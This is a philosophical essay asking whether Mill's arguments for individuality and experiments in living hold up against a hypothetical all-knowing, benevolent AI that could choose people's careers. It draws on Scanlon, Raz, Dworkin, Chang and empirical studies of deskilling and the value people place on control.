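None of these studies measured the judgement Ines needs when she wonders whether to marry, or whether to leave a job that bores her for one that frightens her. But there is reason to expect that judgement to develop like other skills. People who copied answers learned less in school maths, fractions and programming, and it would be surprising if anyone could learn to make decisions about their own life by watching something else make them.

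There is also reason for doubt. Unlike a student who copies an answer and skips the problem, Ines still has to live the life the AI recommends. If she becomes a nurse on its advice, she will find out what it is like to be tired, needed and bored, and she will learn something about herself that she couldn't learn by copying an answer. But she may not learn how to look ahead and decide before she has the experience.

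In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025) thinks the loss would be far wider. He imagines an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human mental work, that acts in humanity's best interests. He predicts that people would still lose their skill in critical thinking, in making decisions and even in caring for one another, since it would become illogical to decide for oneself "only to achieve worse outcomes". He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who can't. Krook is surely right that a better adviser gives people less reason to practise, but how much ability they would then lose is an empirical question, and he offers no measurements.

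A proper test would be hard to run. Researchers would have to recruit two groups of school leavers, have one follow an AI's advice about work, money and friends for ten years, then withdraw the AI and see which group chose better. They would struggle to judge the results, because nobody knows how people's lives would have gone if they had chosen differently. An all-knowing AI could judge them easily, which suggests an objection to Mill.

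### Training without real choices

Most people in rich countries no longer build muscle by carrying sacks and digging fields. Those who want to be strong lift weights, and a good trainer can make them stronger than carrying sacks would have, because the trainer chooses the load, corrects the lift and stops them before they get injured. If mental and moral powers really are like muscular ones, an AI that made all of people's important decisions could still strengthen those powers by giving people exercises designed for that purpose.

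People learn judgement poorly from ordinary life by comparison. Ines will choose a first career once. She will discover the consequences slowly, will find them hard to separate from luck or the effect of her manager, and will never find out how the other career would have gone. The AI knows both results. When she is eighteen, it could give her a hundred detailed cases of people choosing their work, ask her to predict how each would turn out, show her where she had gone wrong, and pick the next case to exercise whatever she was worst at. It could do the same for quarrels, debts and love affairs. By twenty, without having been through a bad marriage, she might have better judgement than her aunts had at sixty.

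Mill's wording allows this. He says that the powers improve only by being used, and Ines would be using hers in all of these cases. He even grants that people can develop under compulsion, since he thinks being held to rigid rules of justice for the sake of others develops "the feelings and ...". He says that restraint in matters affecting nobody else develops only the strength a person may gain by resisting it, but he is thinking of disapproving neighbours, and a demanding teacher is quite different from them.

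The evidence that AI can train people is encouraging, though it concerns schoolwork. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared mathematics hints from a chatbot, hints from human tutors and no help, with 274 participants. People who got the chatbot's hints gained 17%, and those with no help gained 1.85%. The chatbot's hints were not reliably better than the human tutors'. Bastani and colleagues found less benefit. Their tutoring version of a chatbot avoided the harm that the plain chatbot did, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students who used textbooks. Neither study shows that practice on invented cases would improve Ines's decisions about her own life. But the objection supposes a teacher that knows everything about how Ines learns, and the shortcomings of a GPT-4 tutor in 2023 are weak evidence against what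 such a teacher could do.

### Would anyone bother?

Mill would reply, as he does about the subjects of a good despot, that few people think hard unless their thinking might have some practical use. On this view, Ines would abandon the hundred cases by the tenth because she would know that the AI was going to decide anyway.

People's faculties do not always weaken when someone else chooses well for them. People will work extremely hard at something useless if they enjoy it or if somebody is keeping score. Computers have played better chess than any human for many years, but people still get up early to study openings. The Codeforces users whom Yao followed solve puzzles for sport, and some go on to contests that ban AI.

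These people chose their hobbies, however, and Mill's exceptions for a few scholars leave room for them. People who did not care much about the task are more worrying. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants were neither paid for right answers nor penalised for wrong ones, and most of those with the AI used it mainly to get answers. The Turkish students had marks at stake in the exam, and many still relied on the chatbot. An all-knowing AI would foresee this and could hold back its answers, as the Turkish tutor did, or find whatever contest, teacher or group of friends would keep Ines at her exercises. Mill gives us reason to think that many people would need a lot of coaxing, but not that an AI which knew them perfectly would fail to coax them.

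Mill has a better reply for the last powers on his list. Ines can practise foreseeing how a career will go by working through someone else's. It is harder to see how she could practise firmness, which means holding to a decision when she badly wants to give it up, unless something she cares about depends on the decision. In a simulated life she knows that she can stop, and that the sick father she has promised to look after isn't hers. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 paper on AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that an AI that asks about strategy and refuses to supply answers can support students' control over their own learning. But those students were managing their own studies, not an invented person's.

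The AI could avoid this problem by not telling Ines she was in a simulation. She would then be keeping promises to people who didn't exist, and a well-meaning AI would presumably hesitate to do that. Or it could leave her real, low-stakes decisions, such as which of two flats to rent or which evening class to finish. These might be enough to train her firmness, but they would be real choices, so Mill would have been right about that part of the list.

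### Faculties as tools and as ends

How much of the argument is left depends on why people want well-developed faculties. One reason is that they are useful. Bastani and colleagues mention that America's Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot as little as possible, so that they could still fly when it failed. Shen and Tamkin worry that programmers who can't read code won't catch an AI's mistakes. These are good reasons to keep in practice when using any AI that exists, but they don't apply to an AI that makes no mistakes. With such an AI, Ines would hardly need to be good at choosing careers.

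Some faculties would stay useful because nobody can use them on another person's behalf. The AI can tell Ines that a friend is unhappy, but she will be a worse friend if she can't notice it herself. If her feelings have grown dull, she will also enjoy music and company less. Mill thinks that developing a person's individuality brings "a greater fulness of life about his own existence" and makes him more valuable to others.

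The AI's scores of 70 for boat-building and 80 for nursing left out any effect that choosing might have on Ines's abilities. If choosing for herself would sharpen them enough to add more than ten points over her lifetime, an AI that cared only about her welfare would want her to choose. As long as development matters only as a means to welfare, Mill's argument adds one more effect to the AI's calculations but does not limit what it may decide. The experiments found modest effects on narrow skills, so they don't show how often the effect would be large enough to change the AI's decision.

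Mill valued development for its own sake as well as for its results. He grants that a man might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using any of these powers, but asks what his comparative worth as a human being would be. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try cases and even say prayers. He says it would be a considerable loss to replace even the men and women of his own time with these machines, though he thought those people "starved specimens" of what nature could produce. Anyone who agrees will think that if Ines lives the 80-point life with a slack and incurious mind, she loses something that no amount of knowledge or kindness in her adviser can replace.

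This gives the AI a reason to keep Ines's mind sharp, but not yet a reason to let her run her own life. If exercises would develop her further than her own decisions would, then someone who values development for itself should prefer the exercises, and might even make them compulsory. A defender of Mill could say that if Ines trains her judgement on a hundred invented careers but is forbidden to choose a real one, she is like a pianist who plays nothing but scales. That complaint seems fair, but it is now about her never using her powers to live her own life, and it would hold even if those powers were in excellent condition, as they may be.

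## Is choosing one's own life worth anything apart from its results?

Suppose the AI trains Ines's judgement as well as any exercises can, and then makes her a nurse. Her life scores 80, but she did not choose it. Mill asked what a man is worth if others guide him into a good path. The same question applies to Ines, but we can't answer that her powers have withered, because her judgement is well trained.

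Mill's human-shaped machines are a poor comparison for Ines. If we replaced a town's people with machines, we would lose their affections, jokes and worries along with their choices, so our dislike of the exchange doesn't show that the choices were what mattered. A nurse who never chose nursing still has all the rest. Mill next compares human nature to a tree, which has to grow on all sides according to its inward forces, and he later complains of people who think trees look finer clipped into pollards or the shapes of animals. The clipped tree is a better comparison for Ines, since it is alive and may be healthy. But trees don't decide how to grow, so the image supports having a life that suits one's nature, and an AI that knew Ines's nature could find her such a life.

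Mill's remarks on character have the same gap. He says a person has a character only when his desires and impulses are his own, and otherwise has no more character than a steam-engine. But a person can make her own choices without having desires of her own. Ines might choose boat-building freely, but only because everyone in her class admired the same film about it. She might also take up nursing on the AI's orders and find that it suits everything distinctive in her.

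God is the closest thing to an all-knowing ruler that Mill discusses in this chapter. What Mill calls the Calvinistic theory holds that all the good people are capable of lies in obedience, and that the only capacity they need is that of surrendering to God's will. Mill replies that if a good being made us, it is more consistent to believe that this being gave us our faculties to cultivate, and delights in every increase in our powers "of comprehension, of action, or of enjoyment". He does not argue that God might be mistaken. His reply works well against someone who wants to root out those powers, but less well against a God, or an AI, that develops every power Ines has and then chooses her career for her.

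Mill's remaining remark is that a sensible adult's "own mode" of laying out his life is the best because it is his own, even when another plan is better "in itself". This is consistent if "in itself" means "apart from whose plan it is". Nursing is then better than boat-building in itself, but boat-building is better for Ines once we count the fact that she chose it. This is a bold claim about the value of choosing apart from its results, since Mill seems to think that a plan's being one's own makes up the difference whether the gap is ten points or sixty. He gives no argument for it at this point, and turns next to a comparison with coats and boots.

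### How a utilitarian can hold this

The older utilitarian Jeremy Bentham took happiness to be pleasure, and thought everything else, including choosing one's own life, was worth having only for the pleasure it brought or the pain it prevented. Mill thought happiness had parts, and that individuality was one of them, not just a way of getting happiness. He called it "one of the principal ingredients of human happiness", and complained that most people hardly saw any intrinsic worth in it.

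In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill explains how something can become an ingredient of happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a miser who at first wants money only for what it will buy, and after long habit wants it for itself. Mill thinks people can come to care about virtue in the same way. If so, someone who at first wants to run her own life because it gets her what she wants could come to want this for its own sake, and running her own life would then be part of her happiness.

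On The Victorian Web, C. L. Ten discusses James Bogen and Daniel Farrell's defence of this position. They take Mill's "happiness" to mean everything desirable for its own sake, so it can include freedom and individuality as well as pleasant states of mind. Ten objects that this makes individuality part of happiness without showing how much weight it has against other goods. Ines has to give up ten points of other goods to build boats, and a utilitarian needs a utilitarian reason for saying the trade is worth it. Ten adds that many people desire universal conformity for its own sake. By the same reasoning, conformity would be part of their happiness, but Mill gives their desire no weight.

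Ten's objection seems right. If choosing one's life is valuable because people want it for itself, its value will vary from person to person, and it will have none for people who don't care who chooses. If it is valuable for some other reason, Mill needs to say what that reason is. His test for ranking two pleasures is to ask people who know both, but it can't be applied here because no one has both run their own life and lived under a guide that was never wrong.

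### Why people want to choose

Later philosophers have looked for reasons to value choice that don't depend on Mill's theory of happiness. In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks why people would want what happens to depend on how they respond to a set of options. His first example is ordering in a restaurant. The obvious reason to order for yourself is instrumental, since your own choice is usually a good predictor of what you will enjoy. But Scanlon points out that this depends on the circumstances and on who else could choose. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, you may eat better if one of them orders. An all-knowing AI is like a friend who always orders better, so this reason gives Ines no grounds for choosing her own career, and she ends up ten points worse off if she does.

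Scanlon's second reason is that a choice can express something about the person who makes it. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to like it if she chose it, because he wants it to reflect his feelings, his memory of what she likes and the trouble he has taken. He feels the same about his furniture and his lectures, even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do them better. He feels it more strongly about which career to follow and how to live. In *The Significance of Choice* he calls this the demonstrative value of choice, and in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) he calls it representational. The AI can't supply this value. It could tell Scanlon which present would please his wife most, or even pick the same present he would have picked, but the present would then show how attentive the AI had been.

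What a choice would express can also be a reason not to make it. Scanlon gives the example of Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel whom a camp guard forces to decide which of her two children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had decided, because nobody could then have taken the result as a sign that she loved one child more. In a milder case, Scanlon says he might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job. Ines might be grateful to an AI that decided which of her brothers should have their mother's house.

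The third, symbolic reason is about status. Not being allowed to make a decision that others of one's age and kind make for themselves marks one out as less than competent. Scanlon mentions teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes. The editorial *The concise argument* in the Journal of Medical Ethics reports that Tom Walker has made a similar argument about patients, for whom having the option can matter in itself. An adviser AI gives Ines this kind of standing because it has to ask her.

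It is less clear that a ruler AI would insult Ines. If it ran everyone's career, she would be no worse placed than her neighbours, and it is true that she chooses less well than a being that knows everything. But Michael Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), argues that the insult in paternalism comes, more basically, from one party putting its own judgement in place of another's. He thinks we owe people's judgement some deference even when they don't exercise it with full competence. If he is right, treating everyone alike would spare Ines the embarrassment, but the AI would still wrong her.

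Scanlon uses all three reasons to explain when a paternalistic law is likely to seem justified. People must risk a very serious loss if they choose badly, and circumstances must make their choosing a poor protection against it. They must also lose little demonstrative value by not having the choice, and the tendency to choose badly must be so common that the law doesn't treat any group as inferior. Scanlon thinks having to wear a seat belt is a trivial loss. The AI would know whether Ines is likely to choose badly, but a career is one of the things people most want to reflect their own judgement, and the difference between 70 and 80 is hardly a very serious loss.

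An AI could also tailor its decisions to each person more closely than a law can. Scanlon says that moral argument has to work with rough standard values, such as the importance of choosing one's own clothes and companions, because nobody knows what each choice is worth to each person. The AI would know this, and might find that Ines cares a great deal about choosing her trade and not at all about choosing her pension, and choose the pension for her.

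### Being the author of a life

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats being the author of one's own life as good in itself. An autonomous person is partly the author of her life and shapes it by successive decisions. To do this she needs the right mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. As an example of an inadequate range, Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and lives there permanently, with enough food. He can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but he controls nothing that matters. Ines would be in a similar position, though a more comfortable one, if an AI chose her trade, town and husband and left her to choose only her lunch.

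Raz thinks that autonomy has value only when it is used to pursue good things, and that someone who freely chooses a bad life is worse off than someone who ends up in the same life without choosing it. On this view, an AI that steered Ines away from a life of cruelty would take nothing of value from her. The same argument doesn't justify steering her from boat-building into nursing, because boat-building is also a good life, though a less good one.

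Raz's defence of autonomy also depends on the kind of society people live in. He argues that in countries like ours, people choose their careers and marriages, so nobody can do well in them without being comfortable with choosing. He grants that people in other kinds of society have lived well without it. His argument gives Ines a strong reason to choose now, but it may not give her great-granddaughter one if by then an AI has been assigning careers for eighty years and people feel about their work as farmers' children once felt about farming. Raz could still say that their lives lack something, but he would need a different argument to show it.

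The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) that choosing one's own life has value apart from its results. Suppose that Ines becomes a nurse because it is the only work in town, while her cousin chooses nursing from ten good careers. They do the job equally well. Hurka thinks the cousin's life is better in one respect, because she is responsible for more. Both women are responsible for being nurses, but the cousin is also responsible for not being a teacher, a baker or a boat-builder. If exercising agency is good in itself, the cousin's life has more of that good.

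This value doesn't depend on the AI's ignorance, local custom, or the cousin choosing better than someone else would have. It also seems rather small. Adding forty careers to the cousin's list would make her responsible for forty more refusals, but it's hard to believe this would make her life noticeably better. Even if she simply took the AI's advice, she would still have turned down the other careers she had considered. Hurka treats autonomy as one good among several, so he can accept that it is sometimes worth less than what a person gives up for it.

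### A life that its owner endorses

In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin contrasts two views of how a person's opinion of her life affects its value. On the additive view, a life can contain good things whatever the person living it thinks of them, and her approval adds to its value. On the constitutive view, which he prefers, nothing makes her life better unless she endorses it. On this view, if Ines thinks nursing is a waste of her time, the AI can't improve her life by making her do it.

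The claim that something adds value to a person's life only if they endorse it seems too strong. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, including *The Trial*, but it would be odd to conclude that writing the novel contributed nothing to his life. The claim is much more plausible for religion, marriage and work, where half-hearted participation often spoils what makes them valuable.

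An AI, though, could meet the endorsement condition. It would know whether Ines would come to value nursing, and how to help her do so. Dworkin saw a version of this problem, and said that endorsement doesn't count if someone has produced it by hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. But the AI could instead give Ines two years on a good ward, with colleagues she liked, and let her find out how much she valued the work. Her approval at 30 would be sincere and well informed. People who entered a trade because their parents insisted, or married someone their families picked, sometimes come to endorse their lives this way. They still didn't choose what they endorse, so Dworkin's condition protects Ines from a life she rejects but gives her no reason to choose her life herself.

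### The machine that lives for you

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that results are not everything, if "results" means how life feels from the inside. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a tank in which scientists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not only to experience doing them. But our reluctance may partly be attachment to the life we have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, many said they would stay in it.

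In Ines's 80-point life, unlike in the experience machine, her patients are real and really recover. Someone who refuses the machine because he wants contact with reality therefore can't object to the AI on the same grounds.

Nozick then describes a result machine, which would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced. The novel would exist and the friend would be real, but the machine would have done the work. He thinks the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us". This machine is much closer to the AI, and because its results are real, the discomfort is harder to attribute to a fear of illusion. But Ines does the nursing herself. The AI has only made the decision for her, and Nozick's example doesn't show how much of the disturbance comes from having one's decisions made by something else.

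### A bonus or a condition

These accounts suggest two ways to include the value of choice in Ines's numbers. Choosing might add a fixed amount to a life, as Hurka's argument suggests. Or the value of other goods might depend on choice, as it depends on endorsement for Dworkin, so that a good thing counts for less, or for nothing, when somebody else chose it.

Suppose choosing one's own life adds a fixed bonus to its value. Boat-building is then worth 70 plus the bonus if Ines chooses it, and nursing is worth 80 if the AI imposes it. The AI should therefore impose nursing if the bonus is less than ten points and leave her alone if it is more. Persuading her to choose nursing would be better still, since nursing would then earn the bonus too.

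On the other view, the comparison depends on what makes up the 80 points. Suppose 30 come from health, friendships and pleasant evenings, which are good for Ines however she got them, and 50 come from the work itself, from having a vocation and making progress in it. If the work is worth only half as much to someone who didn't choose it, nursing by order gives her 30 plus 25, or 55 points, which is less than the 70 she gets from boats, which she chose. The two lives are equally good if imposing the work removes a fifth of its value.

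| What choosing is worth | Nursing, imposed by the AI | Boat-building, chosen by Ines | Better life for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 70 | Nursing |
| A bonus of 5 | 80 | 75 | Nursing |
| A bonus of 15 | 80 | 85 | Boat-building |
| Work counts half unless chosen | 55 | 70 | Boat-building |
| Work counts for nothing unless chosen | 30 | 70 | Boat-building |

The two views differ when the AI finds something much better. Suppose it discovers a kind of nursing so rewarding that the work is worth 150 and the total is 180. A bonus of 15 for choosing boats is then too small to change the result. If unchosen work counts for half its value, the AI's plan is still better, by 105 to 70. But if unchosen work counts for nothing, imposed nursing is still worth 30, and no improvement in the work can justify imposing it.

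That last view can't be true of every good. An unconscious man is better off when a stranger pulls him from a river, although he chose nothing. The view is more plausible for goods that partly consist in committing oneself to something. A friendship that one person keeps up only because she was told to is hardly a friendship, and John Locke argued that people gain nothing from a religion they are forced to profess. Work seems to lie in between. A surgeon whose father forced her into medicine has still saved her patients and can be proud of it, though she may feel that the career was partly his.

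Scanlon would object to including choice in the sum at all. He holds that the demand to let outcomes depend on people's choices is independent of the demand to promote their welfare, and that the two often conflict. On his view, Ines can have a claim to choose even if choosing makes her life no better. This leaves open how strong such a claim would be and whether it amounts to a right.

### When neither life is better

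All these sums work only if the AI can score the two careers on one scale. The American philosopher Ruth Chang denies that this is always possible. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose Ines has studied nursing and boat-building thoroughly and can't say that either would be the better life. She still can't say when nurses are offered a slightly higher salary, so the two careers weren't exactly equal, or the raise would have tipped the balance. They can still be compared, though. Nursing is plainly better than a miserable job in a bankrupt boatyard. If we improve that job a little at a time until it is the one Ines is considering, Chang thinks it would be strange for one small improvement to make it impossible to compare with nursing.

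The usual reply is that one career really is better and Ines doesn't know which. If so, an all-knowing AI can tell her. If Chang is right, the AI will know everything about both careers and still report that neither is better. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think such cases arise because "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On that view too, the AI might be unable to say that either career is better.

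Chang goes further in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013). She thinks that when the reasons the world supplies leave two options on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing herself to one of them. On this view, once Ines commits herself to boat-building, she has most reason to build boats. Before that, there was no best life for the AI to know. It could have told her everything about boats and hospitals and ruled out thirty worse careers, but it would still have been up to her to commit to boats or hospitals, and that isn't a matter of finding anything out.

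An all-knowing AI could foresee that Ines will commit herself to boats, but that doesn't let it say at the outset that boats are best for her, because a prediction can't create the reason that her commitment will create. Suppose I know that you are going to promise to help me move house on Saturday. I can't treat you as bound on Thursday, before you have promised, and if I make sure that you never get the chance to promise, you will never be bound. In the same way, an AI that sends Ines to the boatyard before she commits herself, to save her the trouble, acts on a reason that doesn't exist yet and, because of what the AI has done, may never exist.

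Ines's commitment is still her own even though the AI can foresee it. Scanlon argues that for our choices to have value, they need to connect in the right way with what we actually like and care about, but they don't need to be independent of outside causes. A friend who knows Ines well may also be able to guess which way she will go, and few people would think this spoils her decision.

A more awkward point for Chang is that people also commit themselves to lives they didn't choose. If the AI made Ines a nurse and she then committed herself to nursing, her own will would apparently create the same kind of reason for that life. Parity therefore means the AI can't justify imposing nursing as the better life, but it doesn't show that Ines would lose anything if the AI tossed a coin for her and she embraced the result. Parity also doesn't help her where one life really is better, as nursing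 is if the scores of 70 and 80 are correct.

### What people will pay to decide

Economists have tested whether people value control for its own sake by seeing what they will give up to keep it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let people make a decision themselves or delegate it to someone else, and found the point at which each person was indifferent between the two. They then had the same people value the gambles that resulted from keeping and from delegating the decision, this time with no decision attached. Most people had been willing to delegate only when it gave them a gamble they valued more than the one they got by deciding themselves.

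Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured a slightly different preference, for having one's pay depend on oneself. Participants and their partners were each going to take a quiz. Participants first estimated how likely they and their partners were to get particular questions right, then repeatedly chose between betting on one of their own answers and betting on one of their partner's. If they had wanted only to earn the most money, given their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. Because the comparison uses each person's own estimates, overconfidence doesn't explain the gap. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

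By choosing boats, Ines would give up 10 points out of 80, or 12.5%, which falls inside that range. This doesn't show that boats are the right choice, because the bets were for only twenty dollars and participants varied widely. In the 2012 draft of *The Control Premium*, more than 80% of participants behaved as if they had a fixed price for control, and the most common price was zero. Just over a quarter would pay something for control, and a few would pay to avoid it.

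The participants also paid for something different from what Ines wants. They were betting on their own performance in a quiz, which has more to do with pride in one's abilities than with directing one's own life. Owens and colleagues showed participants the estimates they had made as they chose, which may have shamed some out of paying for control. Another group, which saw the quiz questions but no estimates, bet on themselves significantly more often, though without the estimates nobody can separate a liking for control from overconfidence.

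Even a perfect measurement would show only what people want, and people can want things that do them no good. Owens and colleagues say that it is easy to see money lost through overconfidence as making a person worse off, but that it is unclear how to regard money she gives up because she prefers control. She may be buying something valuable, or she may resemble Mill's miser. For most of human history, keeping hold of a decision has been a sensible way to avoid being cheated or misunderstood, and a person who has always had good reason to keep control may go on wanting it when the reason has gone. The experiments can't distinguish these two cases, because people would pay for control in both.

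The people who would pay nothing don't prove the opposite either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in *Utilitarianism* Mill treats the fact that people desire something as the only proof that it is desirable. Yet he says in *On Liberty* that the greatest obstacle to individuality is "the indifference of persons in general to the end itself", and he plainly thinks indifferent people are missing something. If Ines were one of them and content to let the AI pick her career, Mill would have to say that authorship was good for her although she didn't want it. He would then need one of the other arguments, such as Raz's or Hurka's, to explain why.

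## What would experiments in living be for if the AI already knew the results?

Mill expected many people not to care about choosing for themselves, and he wrote part of his chapter on individuality to show them what they gain by letting others use their liberty. The first gain he offers is that they might learn something. Even if Ines is happy to let the AI pick her career, this argument gives her a reason to leave her odder neighbours alone, because one of them may find a better way to live that she can copy.

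### What a few original people do for the rest

Mill concedes that very few people would improve on established practice by trying something different. He calls these few "the salt of the earth" and thinks life would stagnate without them. A society can't produce them on demand, since genius "can only breathe freely in an atmosphere of freedom", so it has to let everybody try things and accept many failures. In time people see which new practices deserve to become customs. They can't judge this well beforehand, because anyone who could already see what a new practice would do for them would hardly need somebody else to start it.

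Mill admits that reformers sometimes force improvements on unwilling people. But he thinks liberty is the only source of improvement that never fails, because under it "there are as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". He also thinks people improve by noticing how they differ, since someone with a very different neighbour may see what is wrong with her own habits, or find a way to combine the best of both. He explains Europe's continued improvement in the same way. Its classes and nations took different paths and tried to stop one another, but mostly failed to, and eventually each accepted the good that the others had found.

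*On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) describes the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's reading of these experiments as a search that a whole population makes over time. Muldoon adds that they can show people why some of their existing arrangements work so well. On that view, even a failed experiment can be useful to the people who watched it.

### What one trial is worth

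Suppose that in the days of Ines's great-aunt Rosa, long before the AI, everyone in the town worked at one trade all year. On a scale from 0 to 1, that way of life was worth 0.5 to each of them. Rosa wondered about working at one trade in winter and another in summer. There was a 0.3 chance that this life was worth 0.9 and a 0.7 chance that it was worth only 0.2, so its expected worth was 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, less than the 0.5 she already had. If Rosa and her neighbours each thought only of themselves, nobody would try it.

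But the town has 1,000 people, and the others can watch. If the split year turns out well, each of the other 999 gains 0.4 by copying Rosa, and if it turns out badly, they carry on as before. Their expected gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × 999, or about 120, while Rosa's expected loss is 0.09. The example assumes that one trial settles the question and that the answer is the same for everyone, which Mill would deny. But the trial is worth making even if only one other person resembles Rosa, because that person's expected gain of 0.12 is larger than her expected loss.

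Somebody still has to go first, and Mill's eccentrics are the most likely to do it. Suppose Rosa can't bear being indoors in summer, so the ordinary year is worth only 0.3 to her. She then expects to gain 0.11 by trying the split year, and will try it even if she ignores the benefit to the town. But if her neighbours' contempt would lower its value to her by 0.15, she can expect only 0.26 from it, and she keeps to the ordinary year. By discouraging her, the town loses an expected gain of 120. Mill thought his contemporaries discouraged eccentrics in this way all the time. He says that a man who does "what nobody does", and still more a woman, is disparaged as much as if they had committed a grave moral fault.

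| What the town does | Expected total for 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries the split year | 500 |
| Everybody switches to it at once | 410 |
| Rosa tries it, and the others copy her if it goes well | 619.8 |
| An AI tells everyone which life is better | 620 |

An AI that knows whether the split year is worth 0.9 or 0.2 can tell the town, and then Rosa's trial has no informational value. The AI's advantage over Rosa looks small in the table, at about 0.2, but the example favors experiments by assuming that somebody volunteers and that the result arrives at once. Rosa might need forty years to find out what two trades do to her back, and there may be thousands of other untried ways of life, most of them worse than the ordinary one. The AI could spare many people those worse lives, and it would also help towns where nobody dares to go first.

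Mill could hardly object to advice of this kind. He says that the public has done best when it let itself be guided by the counsels of a more gifted "One or Few", and that such a person can claim only the freedom to point out the way, which is what an adviser AI would be doing.

### Following with one's eyes open

Mill adds that the ordinary person's honour lies in being able to follow such a lead with open eyes. His limit on the value of diversity also concerns what people themselves can see, since he calls diversity good "until mankind are much more capable" of seeing every side of the truth. If Rosa's neighbours change their working year because the AI told them to, they agree with one another but see no more sides of the question than before. Mill thinks agreement is desirable only when it comes from the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions, so on a literal reading, an adviser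 that sees everything does not bring mankind any closer to the point where diversity stops being good.

Mill also considers a world with no discoveries left to make. "If there were nothing new to be done," he asks, "would human intellect cease to be necessary?" He thinks not, because people who keep up good old practices may still forget why they do them, and then do them like cattle. His example is China. He thought wise men had given it unusually good customs and its schools had impressed the best available wisdom on every mind, but it had then stood still for thousands of years. He was wrong about the history, since the Chinese invented printing, gunpowder and paper money during those years. The example also fits an all-knowing AI poorly, because the AI would go on improving the customs, though people could still forget the reasons for them.

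If the river stops freezing in winter, a neighbour who knows why the split year worked can adjust it himself, while one who only copied it has to ask the AI. That difference could matter a great deal with an ordinary adviser, but if the adviser is always there and always right, both neighbours end up with the same working year. To show that the second neighbour has lost something, Mill has to say that understanding one's own way of life is valuable in itself, which is close to what he says about faculties. His argument would be stronger if people's ignorance also made their lives go worse.

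### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) make an argument of this stronger kind in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, an economic theory paper with no data of its own. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. They assume that knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge, and that someone who works to understand her own case adds a little to everyone's general knowledge as a by-product. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault repairs her own system, and if she writes up the solution, strangers benefit for years. Since almost none of that benefit comes back to her, she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Rosa had the same problem, because she would have borne the burden of a trial whose benefits went to other people.

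Each person's expected payoff in the model is

G(X)·a + G(X)·G(Y)·b − (cost of effort).

Here X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, Y is the precision of what she knows about her own case, and G gives the probability that a guess of that precision is close enough to the truth. The constants a and b set how much general knowledge is worth alone and how much the two kinds are worth together. Y rises with her own effort and with the accuracy of the AI's personal advice. Extra precision adds less and less to her chance of being right, so the better the advice, the less she gains from working things out herself. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear, and only people's efforts replenish it. Better advice today reduces those efforts and leaves the next generation with less general knowledge, which makes their own efforts less rewarding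 too.

How far this goes depends on how sharply people cut back their effort when learning brings less benefit, which economists call the elasticity of effort. If the benefit halves, effort halves when the elasticity is 1 and falls to a sixteenth when it is 4. Above 4, a community whose stock of general knowledge falls below a certain level slides towards having none, and if the AI's advice is accurate enough, every community does. Below 4, this doesn't happen, but better advice still shrinks the stock. Under some technical conditions, welfare rises with the accuracy of the advice up to a point, then falls towards what it would be with no knowledge at all as accuracy grows without limit, so an AI that knew everything about Ines would seem to be the worst case.

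The worst case would be an AI that knew everything about Ines and nothing about medicine. In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, the AI gives personal advice and adds no general knowledge. They also consider an AI that makes discoveries. General knowledge then never disappears, although better personal advice still reduces it, and they say that this holds only if the AI's discoveries can't fully replace what people find out. An all-knowing AI wouldn't meet that condition. It could tell people the general truths as well, or combine both kinds of knowledge and tell Ines what to do. A patient who knows no pathology still gets better if she takes the right tablets. In the model, someone with perfect answers to both questions would get the highest payoff with no effort. The model treats her effort only as something that lowers her payoff, whereas Mill thinks that making the effort is part of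 what is good for her.

The argument is more relevant to AIs that learn from people, and the evidence in their case is suggestive. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, new questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for reading an article.

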